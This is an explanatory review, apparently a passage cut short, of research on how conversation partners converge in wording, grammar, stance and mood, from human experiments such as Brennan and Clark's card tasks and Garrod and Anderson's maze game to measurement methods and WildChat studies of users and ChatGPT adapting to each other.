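# How users and language models influence each other over long conversations

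## How people come to talk alike

People who talk together tend to start talking alike. They pick up each other's words and sentence patterns, move toward the same speech rate and accent, and sometimes end up closer in opinion and mood. Researchers call it convergence when one speaker's language, stance or expressed emotion becomes more like the partner's, and divergence when it becomes less like it. A stance is the position someone expresses on a question of fact, value or policy. Psychologists and linguists have studied both convergence and divergence since at least the 1970s, often by giving pairs of people a joint task in a laboratory.

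Many people now hold long conversations with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. More recently, researchers have begun to study whether users and models also come to talk alike, which of them adapts to the other, and how a long conversation affects the model's initial style. They borrow many of their measures and expectations from research on conversations between people.

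### Settling on a name

*Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports an exchange from a series of experiments that Brennan ran with the psychologist Herbert Clark. Two people who could not see each other each had the same set of picture cards and were trying to lay them out in the same order. One described a card as "a fish with different colors", and the other said "yeah" before the description was over. The exchange took a second or two, and neither speaker proposed a rule for naming the card, but the pair called it "fish" from then on.

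Two people who name the same thing independently rarely choose the same word. In the 1980s, George Furnas and colleagues studied the names people give to computer commands and found that any two people picked the same name for the same command between 7% and 18% of the time. To get rid of a file, one person would try "delete" and another "erase" or "kill". Brennan and Clark put the figure at 10% for common objects that people named in separate conversations. Within a conversation, most of this variety disappears. People reuse their partner's words or phrasings for the same thing, which is usually called entrainment.

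The best-known demonstration that pairs build up such agreement over time is a computer game. Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, put two players in separate rooms, each in front of a maze of boxes joined by paths. Each player saw only their own position and goal. Gates blocked some of the paths, and a player's gates changed only when the partner stepped into a box marked as a switch on the player's own screen. A player who got stuck therefore had to find out where the partner was and direct them to the right box. This produced an hour or so of conversation full of descriptions of places. Garrod and Anderson collected 1,396 such descriptions from 56 games played by 29 pairs of Glasgow undergraduates.

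Garrod and Anderson sorted the descriptions into four kinds: 37% traced a path ("go two along and two up"), 23% used a grid ("I'm at C 4"), 23% named a line of boxes and then a place on it, and 17% picked out a shape, such as a rectangle, and a corner of it. To see whether partners matched, they ranked the four kinds by how often each speaker used them and added up the differences between two speakers' rankings. Identical rankings give 0, and unrelated speakers should average 5. Partners differed by 1.87 in the first game and 1.6 in the second, compared with 4.1 and 4.6 for speakers from different pairs.

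The number of pairs who shared a favourite kind of description rose from 10 of 20 in the first game to 19 of 20 in the second. Practice alone doesn't explain this rise. If everybody had discovered the same convenient scheme by playing for long enough, speakers from different pairs would have come to agree as well, but the chance that two speakers picked at random would share a favourite was 28% in the first game and 29% in the second.

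Among the 36 speakers with a clear favourite in both games, the number who favoured shapes fell from nine to two, while the number who favoured the grid rose from four to eleven. So two people can converge by moving together to a scheme that neither favoured at the start, rather than by one copying the other. A researcher who measured only how far each had moved toward the other's opening habits would miss this.

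Partners agreed on more than vocabulary. One pair used "row" only for vertical lines of boxes, and another used it only for horizontal ones. Pairs who counted with phrases like "the third bottom row" tended to call the last row "the very bottom row", presumably because "the bottom row" could now mean more than one line. The pair who said "row two" called the bottom one "row one". Garrod and Anderson concluded that each pair had worked out a small local language, tied to its own mental picture of the maze.

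Brennan and Clark studied what such an agreement consists of by testing whether people would keep using a name after the situation stopped calling for it. In the first round of their card experiments, each target card was the only one of its type, so "fish" or "shoe" was enough. In the second round, the set held several fish and several shoes, so people had to use more specific names. In the third round, the extra cards were gone, but people kept the exact wording of the second round 46–52% of the time, and most of the remaining names were close variants of it. If speakers simply chose the shortest expression that works, they would have gone back to "fish". The figure is high given that people made about eleven references to other objects between mentions of a target, and that the coders counted even a small trimming of the phrase as a change.

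Brennan and Clark call the agreement behind a name a conceptual pact, meaning a temporary agreement to view an object in a particular way. Pairs who had been through four of the crowded rounds held to their longer names more firmly than pairs who had been through one. They also shortened the names with use, so "the rainbow fish with the curved back" could become "the rainbow fish" without the pact changing. In another experiment, people went through four crowded rounds and then four simple ones, and some changed partners in between. Those who kept the same partner tended to keep the long names, while those with a new partner were more likely to go back to "fish". The exchange about the fish shows how this happens. The first speaker used a description that an earlier partner had needed, and the newcomer's "yeah" signalled that it was more detailed than necessary.

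### Repeating a sentence's shape

Card sorters and maze players repeated words and ways of seeing. In 1986 the psychologist Kathryn Bock tested whether people also repeat the grammatical structure of a sentence, even when they repeat none of its words. Her participants, who were not conversing with anyone, heard a sentence, repeated it aloud, and then described an unrelated picture. After a passive such as "the referee was punched by one of the fans", they were more likely to say that a church was struck by lightning than that lightning struck a church. This effect is called syntactic priming. *Thirty years of structural priming* (Dell and Ferreira, 2016) describes Bock's study as the first controlled study of purely structural repetition in speech production.

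Evidence also comes from exchanges between people. Dell and Ferreira recount a 1982 telephone study in which Willem Levelt and Stephanie Kelter asked shopkeepers when they closed. About 60% answered with the preposition, as in "At five", when asked "At what time do you close?", compared with about 40% when asked "What time do you close?" These results don't show whether the shopkeepers were repeating the word "at" or the structure of the question. In 2000 Holly Branigan and colleagues separated the two by having a participant take turns describing pictures with a partner who was secretly following a script. After the partner said "the girl giving the book to the boy", the participant was more likely to use that order for the next picture, rather than the order in "giving the boy the book", even when the verb was different.

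*A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production* (Mahowald, James and colleagues, 2016) pooled 73 papers with over 5,000 participants to estimate the size of the effect. If speakers normally chose a structure half the time, priming would raise that to 63% when the earlier and later sentences shared no important words (an odds ratio of 1.67). It would raise it to 77% when the sentences shared a word, typically the verb (an odds ratio of 3.26). Psychologists call this difference the lexical boost.

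Mahowald and colleagues compared speakers who had just encountered a structure with speakers who had just encountered its competitor, and they excluded neutral baselines. The 13-point difference therefore combines priming in both directions, and a single prime compared with no prime would presumably have a smaller effect. They also found that studies of whether priming happens had adequate statistical power, averaging 82%, while studies of what makes it stronger or weaker averaged only 53%. This low power is a problem because explanations of convergence disagree mostly about what makes priming stronger or weaker.

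Children show the effect at least as strongly. *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming experiments in children*, which covers 37 studies and 2,378 participants, estimates a rise from 50% to 81%, though that figure combines sentences with and without shared words.

### Three explanations

Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod, the same Garrod who ran the maze game, proposed in 2004 that most of this is automatic. In their theory, called interactive alignment, hearing a word or structure activates the same mental representation that a speaker uses to produce it. The activation lingers, so the word or structure just heard is the easiest one to use when the listener's turn comes. This happens to both partners, so their choices grow more alike. It happens with sounds, words, sentence structures and meanings, and a match at one level makes a match at the next more likely, a process they call percolation.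 Partners who share words and structures end up sharing a picture of what they are talking about. Much of the theory's appeal is that neither partner needs to reason about what the other knows.

The explanation in *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the partners a more active role. Speakers cannot tell whether an utterance has been understood until the listener shows it, so the paper divides each contribution to a conversation into a presentation and the partner's evidence of having understood. In one example, a man asks a woman whether she has a car. She checks the last words, he says "yeah", and he has positive evidence that she understood only when she starts to answer "no". A speaker proposes a name for an object in the same way, and the partner can accept it, amend it or let it pass with a "yeah". Once the name is accepted, it is the sensible choice for next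 time.

Garrod and Anderson connected this to the philosopher David Lewis's theory of conventions. When a telephone call drops, both parties want exactly one of them to ring back, and the obvious choice is whoever did so last time. People can follow a precedent like this without having made a pact. *When conceptual pacts are broken* distinguishes two reasons a name may persist. It may have become associated with the object, or it may be part of an understanding reached with one particular person. Only the second gives people a reason to behave differently with someone else.

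The third and oldest explanation is social. Howard Giles and colleagues began in the 1970s by studying accents and languages, where choosing how to speak also means choosing whom to resemble. In their theory, accommodation means adjusting how one speaks toward or away from a partner's way of speaking. People move closer when they want approval or an easier conversation, and they keep their distance or move away when they want to show they belong to a different group. Michael Natale found in 1975 that speakers with a strong need for approval shifted further toward a partner's loudness and pause length. Lower-status speakers usually adjust more, as when a job candidate adapts to an interviewer who has little reason to adapt in return.

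Listeners also care why a speaker converges. In an experiment by Giles and a colleague, French Canadians responded more warmly to an English Canadian who switched into French when they thought the speaker wanted to break down cultural barriers than when they thought the situation had forced the switch. A mechanical account of convergence can't explain this difference.

All three accounts allow convergence to grow during a conversation, so growth alone does little to show which is right. In interactive alignment, convergence builds up because each match leads to more. A pact should form early, once the pair finds a name that works, and become harder to dislodge with each use. Brennan and Clark saw this when they compared pairs after four rounds with several similar objects and after only one. Giles's theory doesn't specify when convergence should happen, and a speaker who takes offence halfway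 through may start to talk less like the other person.

Whether alignment depends on the partner is more informative. If priming were the only cause, a structure should carry over equally well whoever uttered it. This seems roughly true of sentence structure, since Mahowald and colleagues found no clear difference between experiments in which a live partner supplied the prime and those without one. The partner clearly matters for names, as the switch to a newcomer showed, but Brennan is cautious about why. Speakers may remember sharing a name with a certain person, whose presence then reminds them of it. Or they may start with the old name and drop it when the newcomer reacts, which requires only attention to the current partner, not special memory for partners. The partner also matters in accommodation theory, but because of status, liking and group membership, so the same speaker could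 behave quite differently with two strangers.

How much priming should remain after a conversation ends depends on what causes it. Bock and Griffin (2000), in *The Persistence of Structural Priming*, contrast two explanations, a brief activation that fades and a lasting change in how the speaker produces sentences, which is a form of learning. Dell and Ferreira's summary of the evidence favours learning. Priming was undiminished after ten intervening sentences, the effects of many primes added up, and in one study the accumulated effect lasted a week. Priming also occurred in people with amnesia who could not recall the sentences they had heard. The lexical boost, by contrast, disappears within a sentence or so, and may depend on conscious memory of what was said.

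A speaker would carry a learned habit of this kind into the next conversation with anyone. A pact should apply again only when the same partner returns, and a social adjustment should last about as long as the speaker wants to please the partner. The experiments suggest that sentence structure behaves more like a habit and object names more like a pact, so a single mechanism is unlikely to explain all convergence.

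### Ordinary conversation

Most of these results come from tasks that force people to describe the same things repeatedly. In Branigan's experiments, participants could only describe a picture or ask their partner to repeat a description. People in everyday conversation have less reason to match each other and plenty of reason to say something new. *Divergence in Dialogue* (Healey, Purver and Howes, 2014) tested whether syntactic convergence appears in everyday conversation.

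They used two collections of recorded British conversation. One held 6,616 turns from 92 people, with grammatical structures marked by hand, and the other held 95,169 turns from 2,020 people, analysed by a computer program. (A turn is what one party says before the other speaks.) For every turn, they calculated how much grammatical structure it shared with each of the partner's previous five turns. English sentences resemble each other a good deal, so much of this overlap arises by chance. To measure how much, they built artificial conversations in which a person's real turns alternated with turns drawn at random from elsewhere in the collection. They also allowed for repeated words, because people who reuse a verb tend to reuse the structure that goes with it.

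People repeated their partner's structures less often than chance in the very next turn. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall was small in both collections, at 0.024 in the smaller and 0.011 in the larger. Interactive alignment predicts that repetition is strongest right after the prime and fades with distance, but here it started below chance and rose toward it. Speakers also did not repeat their own structures more often than chance.

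One exchange in the recordings suggests why speakers' grammar diverges. Somebody remarks that it is Eileen's anniversary as well, and the reply is "Oh bugger Eileen!" The second speaker repeats the name because the topic is the same, but changes the grammar because they are doing something different with it. Healey and colleagues conclude that the need to respond productively overwhelms whatever priming there is. Priming may therefore still operate, but on their account it does not govern conversation. They found this divergence in structure after correcting for shared words, so two people could still sound quite alike overall.

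Earlier studies reviewed by Healey and colleagues suggested that whether people repeat each other's grammatical structures depends on the setting. David Reitter and colleagues found that people repeated their partner's structures more often than chance when describing routes to each other face to face, but less often than chance when chatting by telephone about set topics. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026), a study of conversations between people and AI systems, collects further cases. In one, partners solving a problem together grew less alike in words and structures over time but more alike in meaning. In another, partners' wording diverged even as they understood each other better. One possible explanation is that people who have divided up a job no longer need to talk alike, because one is now narrating and the other listening.

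This matters for comparisons with chatbots, because the user and the model have different roles from the first message: one asks and the other answers. A human pair with equal roles and a maze to escape from is therefore a high standard to hold them to. Any claim that two parties have converged also needs a figure for how alike they would have looked by chance.

### Opinions and moods

The evidence that people's stances converge is older than most of the work on wording, but less of it comes from conversation. The usual starting point is Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which a student sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were Asch's accomplices, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students followed the group in about 37% of their answers on those rounds, while students who judged the lines without a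 group made errors less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of those who faced the group never followed it.

That is a large effect, though it came from a unanimous group, and nobody argued for an answer. When Asch let students write their answers down in private, far fewer followed the majority, so much of what he measured was public agreement without a change of mind. Any study that infers people's opinions from what they say to a partner has the same ambiguity.

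Research on what Tory Higgins calls shared reality describes something closer to a real change of mind, in which speakers adjust what they say for social reasons and end up believing some of it. In 1978 Higgins and William Rholes had students read an ambiguous description of a man and then describe him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions toward the listener's attitude, and their own memory of the man later showed the same slant. Students who knew the listener's attitude but never wrote a description did not show this shift, so writing it appears to have mattered.

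Emotional contagion is the spread of emotion, felt or expressed, from one person to another. In person, it could spread through facial expressions and tone of voice, which a typed chat lacks. The largest test with text alone was an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, which Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published in 2014. For a week, they showed users fewer of their friends' positive posts, or fewer of the negative ones. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The larger difference was about a tenth of a percentage point, or 0.02 standard deviations.

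An effect of that size is too small to see in any one person. But reading a feed is a weak form of exposure, since most posts are not addressed to the reader and nobody replies, and counting emotional words is a crude way to detect a mood. The study shows that emotion can spread through text without faces or voices. It provides little evidence of how much would spread between two parties who write to each other for an hour.

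### Talking to computers before language models

People were borrowing words from machines decades before chatbots could hold long conversations. Brennan ran two experiments with Stony Brook students who believed they were questioning a database, typing in the first and speaking in the second. The computer was simulated. If a student asked what college Aida attends, the system might answer in the student's own terms, as it did a third of the time. Another third of the time it substituted its own word without comment, replying that the "school" Aida attends is Williams. In the remaining cases it first asked whether the student meant "school" by "college".

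After the explicit query, 94% of students in the typed version and 88% in the spoken version switched to the system's word the next time. After the quiet substitution, 37% switched when typing and 58% when speaking, even though the system had interpreted their original word correctly and they had no need to change it.

Students who could refer to the same item again immediately adopted the system's word more often than those who had to ask about other things first (72% versus 59% in typing, 87% versus 59% in speech). Some of the borrowing fades with delay, as priming from a recently heard word would, but much of it remains.

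Brennan compared the 58% with the 46–52% from the card experiments and concluded that people are at least as likely to adopt a computer's terms as a human partner's. The comparison is loose because the card sorters were keeping a name they had already agreed on, whereas the database users were giving up their own. The rate in the typed condition, which looks most like a modern chat, was also lower than either figure.

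She also doubted that the reasons were the same, and used a separate term for what happens with machines. People can negotiate over a name, but most systems of the time could not. Her student Justina Ohaeri suggested that people adopt a system's words to avoid errors, because they expect the system to be inflexible.

Branigan and colleagues later tested that idea by varying only what people believed about their partner. In experiments published in 2011, participants took turns naming pictures with an unseen partner, supposedly a person in some cases and a computer in others. The partner's responses were scripted in both cases. Participants reused the partner's less common names more often when they thought it was a computer, and more often still when they thought the computer was basic rather than advanced. Priming alone cannot explain these differences, since the words on the screen were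 the same; people were making allowances for a partner they thought was limited.

Users may also defer to a fluent language model in the way Giles described. Without that deference, they should borrow less from a model the more capable they believe it to be.

### What a language model brings to a conversation

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate what text should come next, given the text so far. Training sets the weights, and an ordinary chat does not change them, however long it is.

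The context, meaning all the text the model reads before it produces its next reply, does change. It usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever deploys the model, followed by the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. Each new reply depends on all of this text. If a model picks up a user's nickname for a project, it does so because the nickname is in the context. The model's own earlier phrasings are there too, and it can repeat those just as easily.

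A language model starts each new chat with the same weights and an empty context, unless the product copies in notes from earlier chats. Bock and Griffin proposed that priming in people is a form of learning. If they are right, the user, unlike the model, leaves the conversation slightly changed.

A model also has habits before a conversation begins. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to continue text of every kind, and at that point it can take on almost any voice. In post-training, developers train it further on examples and ratings of how an assistant should behave. This gives it stable tendencies, or dispositions, such as warmth, caution, or a preference for certain values. The dispositions it shows when nothing in the context asks for others are its default character. All users start with the same default, however differently they talk, and any movement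 toward a user has to be measured from it.

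## How convergence is measured

To show convergence, a researcher needs evidence that one party wrote differently because of how the other wrote. Shared words alone don't show this. If a user asks a chatbot about a leaking boiler, both will write "boiler" many times because there is hardly another way to discuss the problem, not because either has adapted to the other. How good the evidence is depends partly on what the researcher counts and what they compare the count with.

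### Matching on function words

Function words are grammatical words such as "the", "of", "and", "it" and "not". People use them whatever the topic and pay them little attention. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, point out that it is hard to say how many prepositions you used in the sentence you just spoke. Most studies count function words with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that uses a dictionary to sort words into categories.

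With counts of this kind, Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002), in *Linguistic style matching in social interaction*, found that people match each other both over a whole conversation and from turn to turn. They used correlations. Psychologists now more often use a simpler formula for language style matching (LSM). For a single category, such as prepositions, it is

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001)

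where a and b are the percentages of each party's words that are prepositions. The small constant prevents division by zero. The overall score is the average across categories, usually nine of them, and runs from 0 to 1.

If prepositions make up 12% of a model's words and 8% of a user's, the score is 1 − 4/20, or 0.80. Because the difference is divided by the sum of the two rates, the same difference lowers the score more when the category is rare. Rates of 1% and 3% score 0.50, while rates of 19% and 21% score 0.95.

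Swapping a and b leaves the score unchanged, so it can't show who moved. It would rise from 0.80 to 1 if the user went up from 8% to 12%, if the model came down from 12% to 8%, or if they met at 10%. A high score may not reflect any movement, because two partners may have been alike to begin with, as Doyle and Frank (2016) note in *Investigating the Sources of Linguistic Alignment in Conversation*. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* raises the same possibility about the finding that people who match each other get on better.

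Chang and Wang (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, calculated style matching for 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 recruited people from 75 countries talked to models such as GPT-4 and Claude-2. To find out who was adapting, they added a Granger test, which checks whether one party's earlier behaviour helps predict the other's later behaviour. The conversations averaged about three and a half exchanges, so there was little earlier behaviour to predict from. They also measured matching on 112 LIWC features, including emotional and cognitive ones, which depend more on the topic than function words do.

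### A score with a direction

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee used a score that treats the two parties separately. It measures how much more often B's replies contain a feature when A's message has just contained it:

score of B toward A = P(reply has the feature, given that the message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

Suppose a user sends 100 messages, a model answers each one, and the feature is a negation such as "not" or "never".

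| | Reply has a negation | Reply has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message has a negation | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Message has none | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The model uses a negation in 30 of its 100 replies, and in 20 of the 40 replies to messages with a negation. Its score is the difference between the two rates, 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. A score of zero would mean that the user's negations made no difference, and a negative score would mean divergence. To score the user, the researcher pairs each of the model's replies with the user's next message and counts again. The same calculation would work for any feature a coder can mark as present or absent, such as an angry tone or agreement with a claim.

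A correlation would count the ten replies in the second row that contain a negation as failures to match. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee think this is wrong. A message like "What?" is too short to contain an article, but the person replying wouldn't leave out articles to match it.

In "Chameleons in Imagined Conversations" (2011), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee applied a convergence score to 220,579 exchanges from film scripts and found that characters converged on all nine families of function words they tested. The scriptwriters chose the words, and they had no social reason to match anyone. A positive score is therefore not enough to show that a speaker, whether a person or a language model, wants approval.

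The score also depends on how often the partner uses the feature. It equals the share of messages without the feature, multiplied by the difference between how often replies use the feature after messages that contain it and after messages that don't. In the example, that is 0.60 × (0.50 − 0.17), or 0.20. If 90 of the 100 messages had contained a negation and the model had responded to each kind of message as before, the score would have been 0.03.

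This matters for chatbots because their messages are long. *Who Accommodates Whom?* analysed GPT-4o conversations in which the median message was 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) for users and 271 for the model. Nearly every message that long contains an article, so a user's score for articles will be close to zero because there are almost no model messages without one to compare with. The model's score will also be low, since its replies contain articles whatever the user writes. Comparing the two scores is safer for rarer features, though the difference in message length can still distort the comparison.

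Doyle and Frank avoid this problem by measuring the share of words in a reply that belong to the category, instead of whether the reply contains any. They then compare replies to messages that contain words from the category with replies to messages that don't. They tested this method on simulated conversations with a known amount of alignment and replies of 1 to 50 words. It recovered the correct amount at every length, while an earlier method that recorded only presence or absence gave inaccurate estimates as length varied.

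In real telephone calls and Twitter exchanges, people repeated particular words, but there was very little sign that one word made them more likely to use a different word from the same category. A speaker who has just heard "never" may say "never" again without using other negations more often. Some of what researchers describe as style matching, based on function-word scores, may therefore be entrainment on single words.

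### Comparing partners with strangers

A within-versus-between design assumes that if two parties have adapted to each other, each should resemble its actual partner more than it resembles someone else's partner. *Who Accommodates Whom?* applies this design to 1,319 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. Each conversation had at least five turn pairs, and the analysis covers the first ten turns after the opening exchange.

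For each user message, the researchers calculated its similarity to the model's previous reply, using the rates of ten kinds of function word. They then calculated its similarity to a model reply drawn at random from another conversation. A regression combined the two:

similarity = β0 + β1 × (own partner) + β2 × (turn) + β3 × (own partner × turn)

"Own partner" is 1 for the real pair and 0 for the random one. β1 is the average gap in similarity between the two, β2 shows whether similarity to strangers changes over the conversation, and β3 shows whether the gap widens.

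A gap on the user's side may arise because the user adapted to the model, or because the model's last reply had already echoed the user's earlier messages. The researchers therefore also compared each model reply with the user message before it. This doesn't completely separate the two causes, because earlier turns have already influenced both messages in every pair. The change over time is more informative. If the gap widens on the user's side but stays level on the model's, growing adaptation by the model is unlikely to be the cause.

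The study drew strangers without regard to topic, so a user asking about Python code was probably compared with a reply about something else, and part of the average gap must come from differences in topic. Drawing strangers from conversations about the same topic would reduce that part.

Another problem is that every stranger on the model's side was also GPT-4o. A user who drifts toward GPT-4o's general style will resemble both the real partner and the stranger more, so the gap does not change. Such a drift should appear in β2 instead. That coefficient was close to zero, which is evidence against a general drift during the turns studied.

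A stricter baseline is the same speaker with a different partner. In *Measuring acoustic-prosodic entrainment with respect to multiple levels and dimensions*, Levitan and Hirschberg recorded thirteen people playing cooperative computer games in pairs. Eleven came back on another day and played with someone new. Speakers' loudness was closer to their partner's than to their own in the other session, which is strong evidence that they had changed how they spoke. Their speaking rate was closer to their partner's than to strangers', but closest to their own in the other session. For a chatbot user, the equivalent baseline would be their messages to a different model or to another person.

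### Matching, growing and lasting

A study can measure whether one side matches the other, whether the matching grows over successive turns, or whether it lasts after the conversation, and the results can differ. In Levitan and Hirschberg's recordings, partners were already close in loudness during the first half of the first game and became closer in the second half. On two measures of voice quality, they were close only in the second half. Speakers can also change in the same direction without getting closer, as when a quiet speaker gets a little louder each time a loud one does.

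The directional score and the within-versus-between gap measure different aspects of growth in convergence. Suppose a model uses negations in half its messages throughout a conversation. Early on, the user uses them in 20% of messages overall and in 30% of those that follow a model message containing one. Later, these rates are 40% and 50%. The directional score is 0.10 both times because the user responds to each negation as strongly as before, but the difference between the user's overall rate and the model's has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10.

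This could happen if each small adjustment partly persisted into the next message. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, makes the same point to reconcile two studies of WildChat that seem to disagree. Blevins found no consistent change in the directional score over conversations of two to ten turn pairs, while *Who Accommodates Whom?* reports that users grew more similar to the model in pronoun use. The choice of measure may not fully explain the difference, because the studies also used different conversations. Blevins sampled eight languages and older ChatGPT models.

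Researchers can't tell from a single conversation whether convergence lasts, using either measure. *From partners to populations* (2021) describes an experiment in which people changed partners three times. The researchers checked whether speakers shared words with their current partner and with people they weren't currently talking to. Overlap between people who weren't current partners grew, as it would if they carried wording from one conversation into the next. To test a chatbot user this way, researchers would need to see what the user writes to somebody else before and after the chat. They can test a model within the conversation by copying the context at several points and adding the same question to each copy.

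### What else can look like convergence

Shared topic is the most obvious confound, and it affects nouns most. Studying function words reduces the problem, but a story still needs more past-tense auxiliaries than a recipe does, so both speakers will use more of them. To check for this, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee compared a character's line with the partner's second reply after it instead of the first. The topic would usually be the same, but the reply was no longer a direct response to the line. Convergence fell for every family of function words. It also fell when they shuffled the order of each character's lines within a conversation. The convergence lost in the shuffle depends on who said what just before, and the rest may come from the topic or the setting.

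Blevins took the 100 most frequent nouns in each collection and, where a suitable dictionary existed, kept only those with at least one synonym. This removes words for which the speaker had no alternative, but it doesn't control for topic, because "car" has a synonym and most people talking about cars will still say "car". The better control is to have the partner deliberately use a different word, as Brennan did with her simulated database, and see whether the speaker switches.

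Topic and style can move in opposite directions. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, an analysis of 148,484 conversations between people and AI systems in mainland China and Hong Kong, reports convergence in meaning in about 77% of cases and divergence in linguistic form in about 57%. A measure that combined the two could show either convergence or divergence.

Reply length can create apparent convergence, because long messages tend to get long replies, and a longer reply is more likely to contain any given kind of word. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, note that this would produce apparent coordination even on words whose second letter is "r". They reanalysed US Supreme Court arguments and discussions between Wikipedia editors, where earlier work had found style matching. They measured coordination using mutual information,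 which is how much knowing about the message reduces uncertainty about the reply.

When Gao and colleagues compared only replies of similar length, the apparent matching in the court data shrank by a factor of about five for articles and nearly seven for impersonal pronouns. In one direction, matching fell almost to zero in five of the eight categories. Most of the difference between lawyers and judges, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of status, also disappeared. When Gao and colleagues then shuffled the replies within each dialogue, the link between message length and reply length weakened, so people were adjusting the length of their replies turn by turn, even where they weren't adjusting their style.

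Users often paste long documents into chats, which also makes convergence harder to measure. The function words in a pasted essay may be someone else's, and a model asked to correct the essay will repeat most of them. Researchers can remove pasted text before counting function words.

If people who write like the model enjoy the conversation more and stay longer, average similarity will rise with turns even though nobody has changed. Researchers can avoid this error by following the same conversations from start to finish. *Who Accommodates Whom?* calculated a separate slope for each conversation, and also found almost no correlation (0.01) between a conversation's length and its average similarity. Neither check covers people who left before the fifth turn pair, because the study excluded them. An experiment with a fixed number of turns would include these people, provided that few participants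 drop out.

WildChat users chose to let others read their conversations, and may differ from people who wouldn't. Statistical adjustment can't fully correct for this without information about the missing users. Recruiting participants and recording everything they write avoids this kind of selection, though volunteers with a task to complete may not behave like people at home. Experiments can also control the chatbot's style. *Mind the Style* (2026) had participants use either a friendly or a direct version of a chatbot called NAVI, and found no evidence that they adapted to its style in message length, vocabulary or grammar. If the chatbot's style stays fixed, any convergence must come from the user. But a model told to be friendly can still pick up a user's phrasing, so a scripted partner like the one in Branigan's experiments gives firmer control.

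Simulated users, which are language models instructed to play the user, will probably match the other model's language more than a person would, and they may write like it from the start. Blevins found that ChatGPT matched its users' function words about twice as strongly as users matched ChatGPT's. The only full control is to use people, but researchers who use simulated users can measure how much they differ from people. *Do language models accommodate their users?* has models complete existing human dialogues and compares each result with what the person originally said. The topic and the preceding messages are the same for both, so any difference comes from who is replying. Researchers could test a simulated user in the same way, by having it write the next user message in a real chat and comparing that with the one the person sent.

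## Wording: who adapts to whom

In ordinary chats, a language model adapts its wording to the user more than the user adapts to the model. Two studies of WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, measured adaptation in both directions, and both found this. They differ on what happens as a conversation goes on, and neither provides much evidence about long conversations. Blevins studied conversations of two to ten turn pairs (a turn pair is a user message and the model's reply). *Who Accommodates Whom?* covers roughly the first ten turn pairs of conversations that averaged about 18.

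### Both sides of the same conversation

Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in each of eight languages, and scored the user and the model separately on how strongly their nouns and function words followed those in the previous message. For comparison, Blevins also scored two collections of English dialogue between people: DailyDialog, which contains everyday conversations from English-language learning, and chat logs in which people helped each other with the Ubuntu operating system.

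| Who is replying | Function words (average) | Negations | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to its user | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| People asking for help with Ubuntu | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| People giving help with Ubuntu | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

The ChatGPT rows are for English. Users matched ChatGPT about as closely as people matched each other, except on negations. People talking to each other showed almost no tendency to answer one negation with another, but ChatGPT's users did, possibly because the model matched their negations so strongly. ChatGPT's scores were twice its users' for function words and three times theirs for nouns.

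Message length probably explains some of the difference for nouns. The English ChatGPT sample averages about 430 tokens per turn pair, compared with about 40 in the Ubuntu logs and 28 in DailyDialog. A long ChatGPT reply has more room to repeat a user's nouns than a short question has to repeat ChatGPT's. A fairer test would compare ChatGPT's replies with human replies of the same length.

The result for function words is more secure, because *Who Accommodates Whom?* reached nearly the same ratio by comparing partners with strangers. In its 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the gap in similarity between the two averaged 0.068 for the model and 0.037 for the user. (The model's figure equals the one in the table by coincidence, since the scales differ.)

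ChatGPT also scored higher than its users in all eight of Blevins's languages. Its average for function words ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, while its users' average ranged from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian. The Italian averages cover only five of the nine categories, so comparisons between languages are rough. The model's noun score was highest in Chinese, at 0.590, and its function-word score there was the second lowest among the eight languages.

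*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* found a similar split in 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, with meaning usually converging and linguistic form often diverging. For example, when a user types a short question and the model answers in several tidy paragraphs, they are discussing the same thing in very different styles. The study describes the accommodation as AI-led, presumably because the model adjusted more than the user did. Convergence varied with where people lived, how closely the conversation kept to one topic, and whether it contained long sentences and emoji.

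### The first reply and the later ones

According to *Who Accommodates Whom?*, GPT-4o did most of its adapting in its first reply. Its gap was 0.171 in that reply, then fell to about 0.068 and stayed there for the next ten. The user's gap started lower and grew by about 0.004 per turn, rising on the fitted line from about 0.02 to about 0.05 over ten turns, close to the model's level.

Style may not be the only reason the first figure is so large. For instance, users may have opened by pasting in a text for the model to edit. The researchers also mention system prompts and memory settings, which are missing from the logs.

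The users' growth came entirely from two kinds of pronoun, those like "I" and those like "you". If priming were the cause, articles and prepositions should have shown the same growth, since users read plenty of both. The researchers therefore suggest that users were changing how they presented themselves. Part of the change may be what people do as a conversation goes on, because strangers in Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls, also said "I" less over time.

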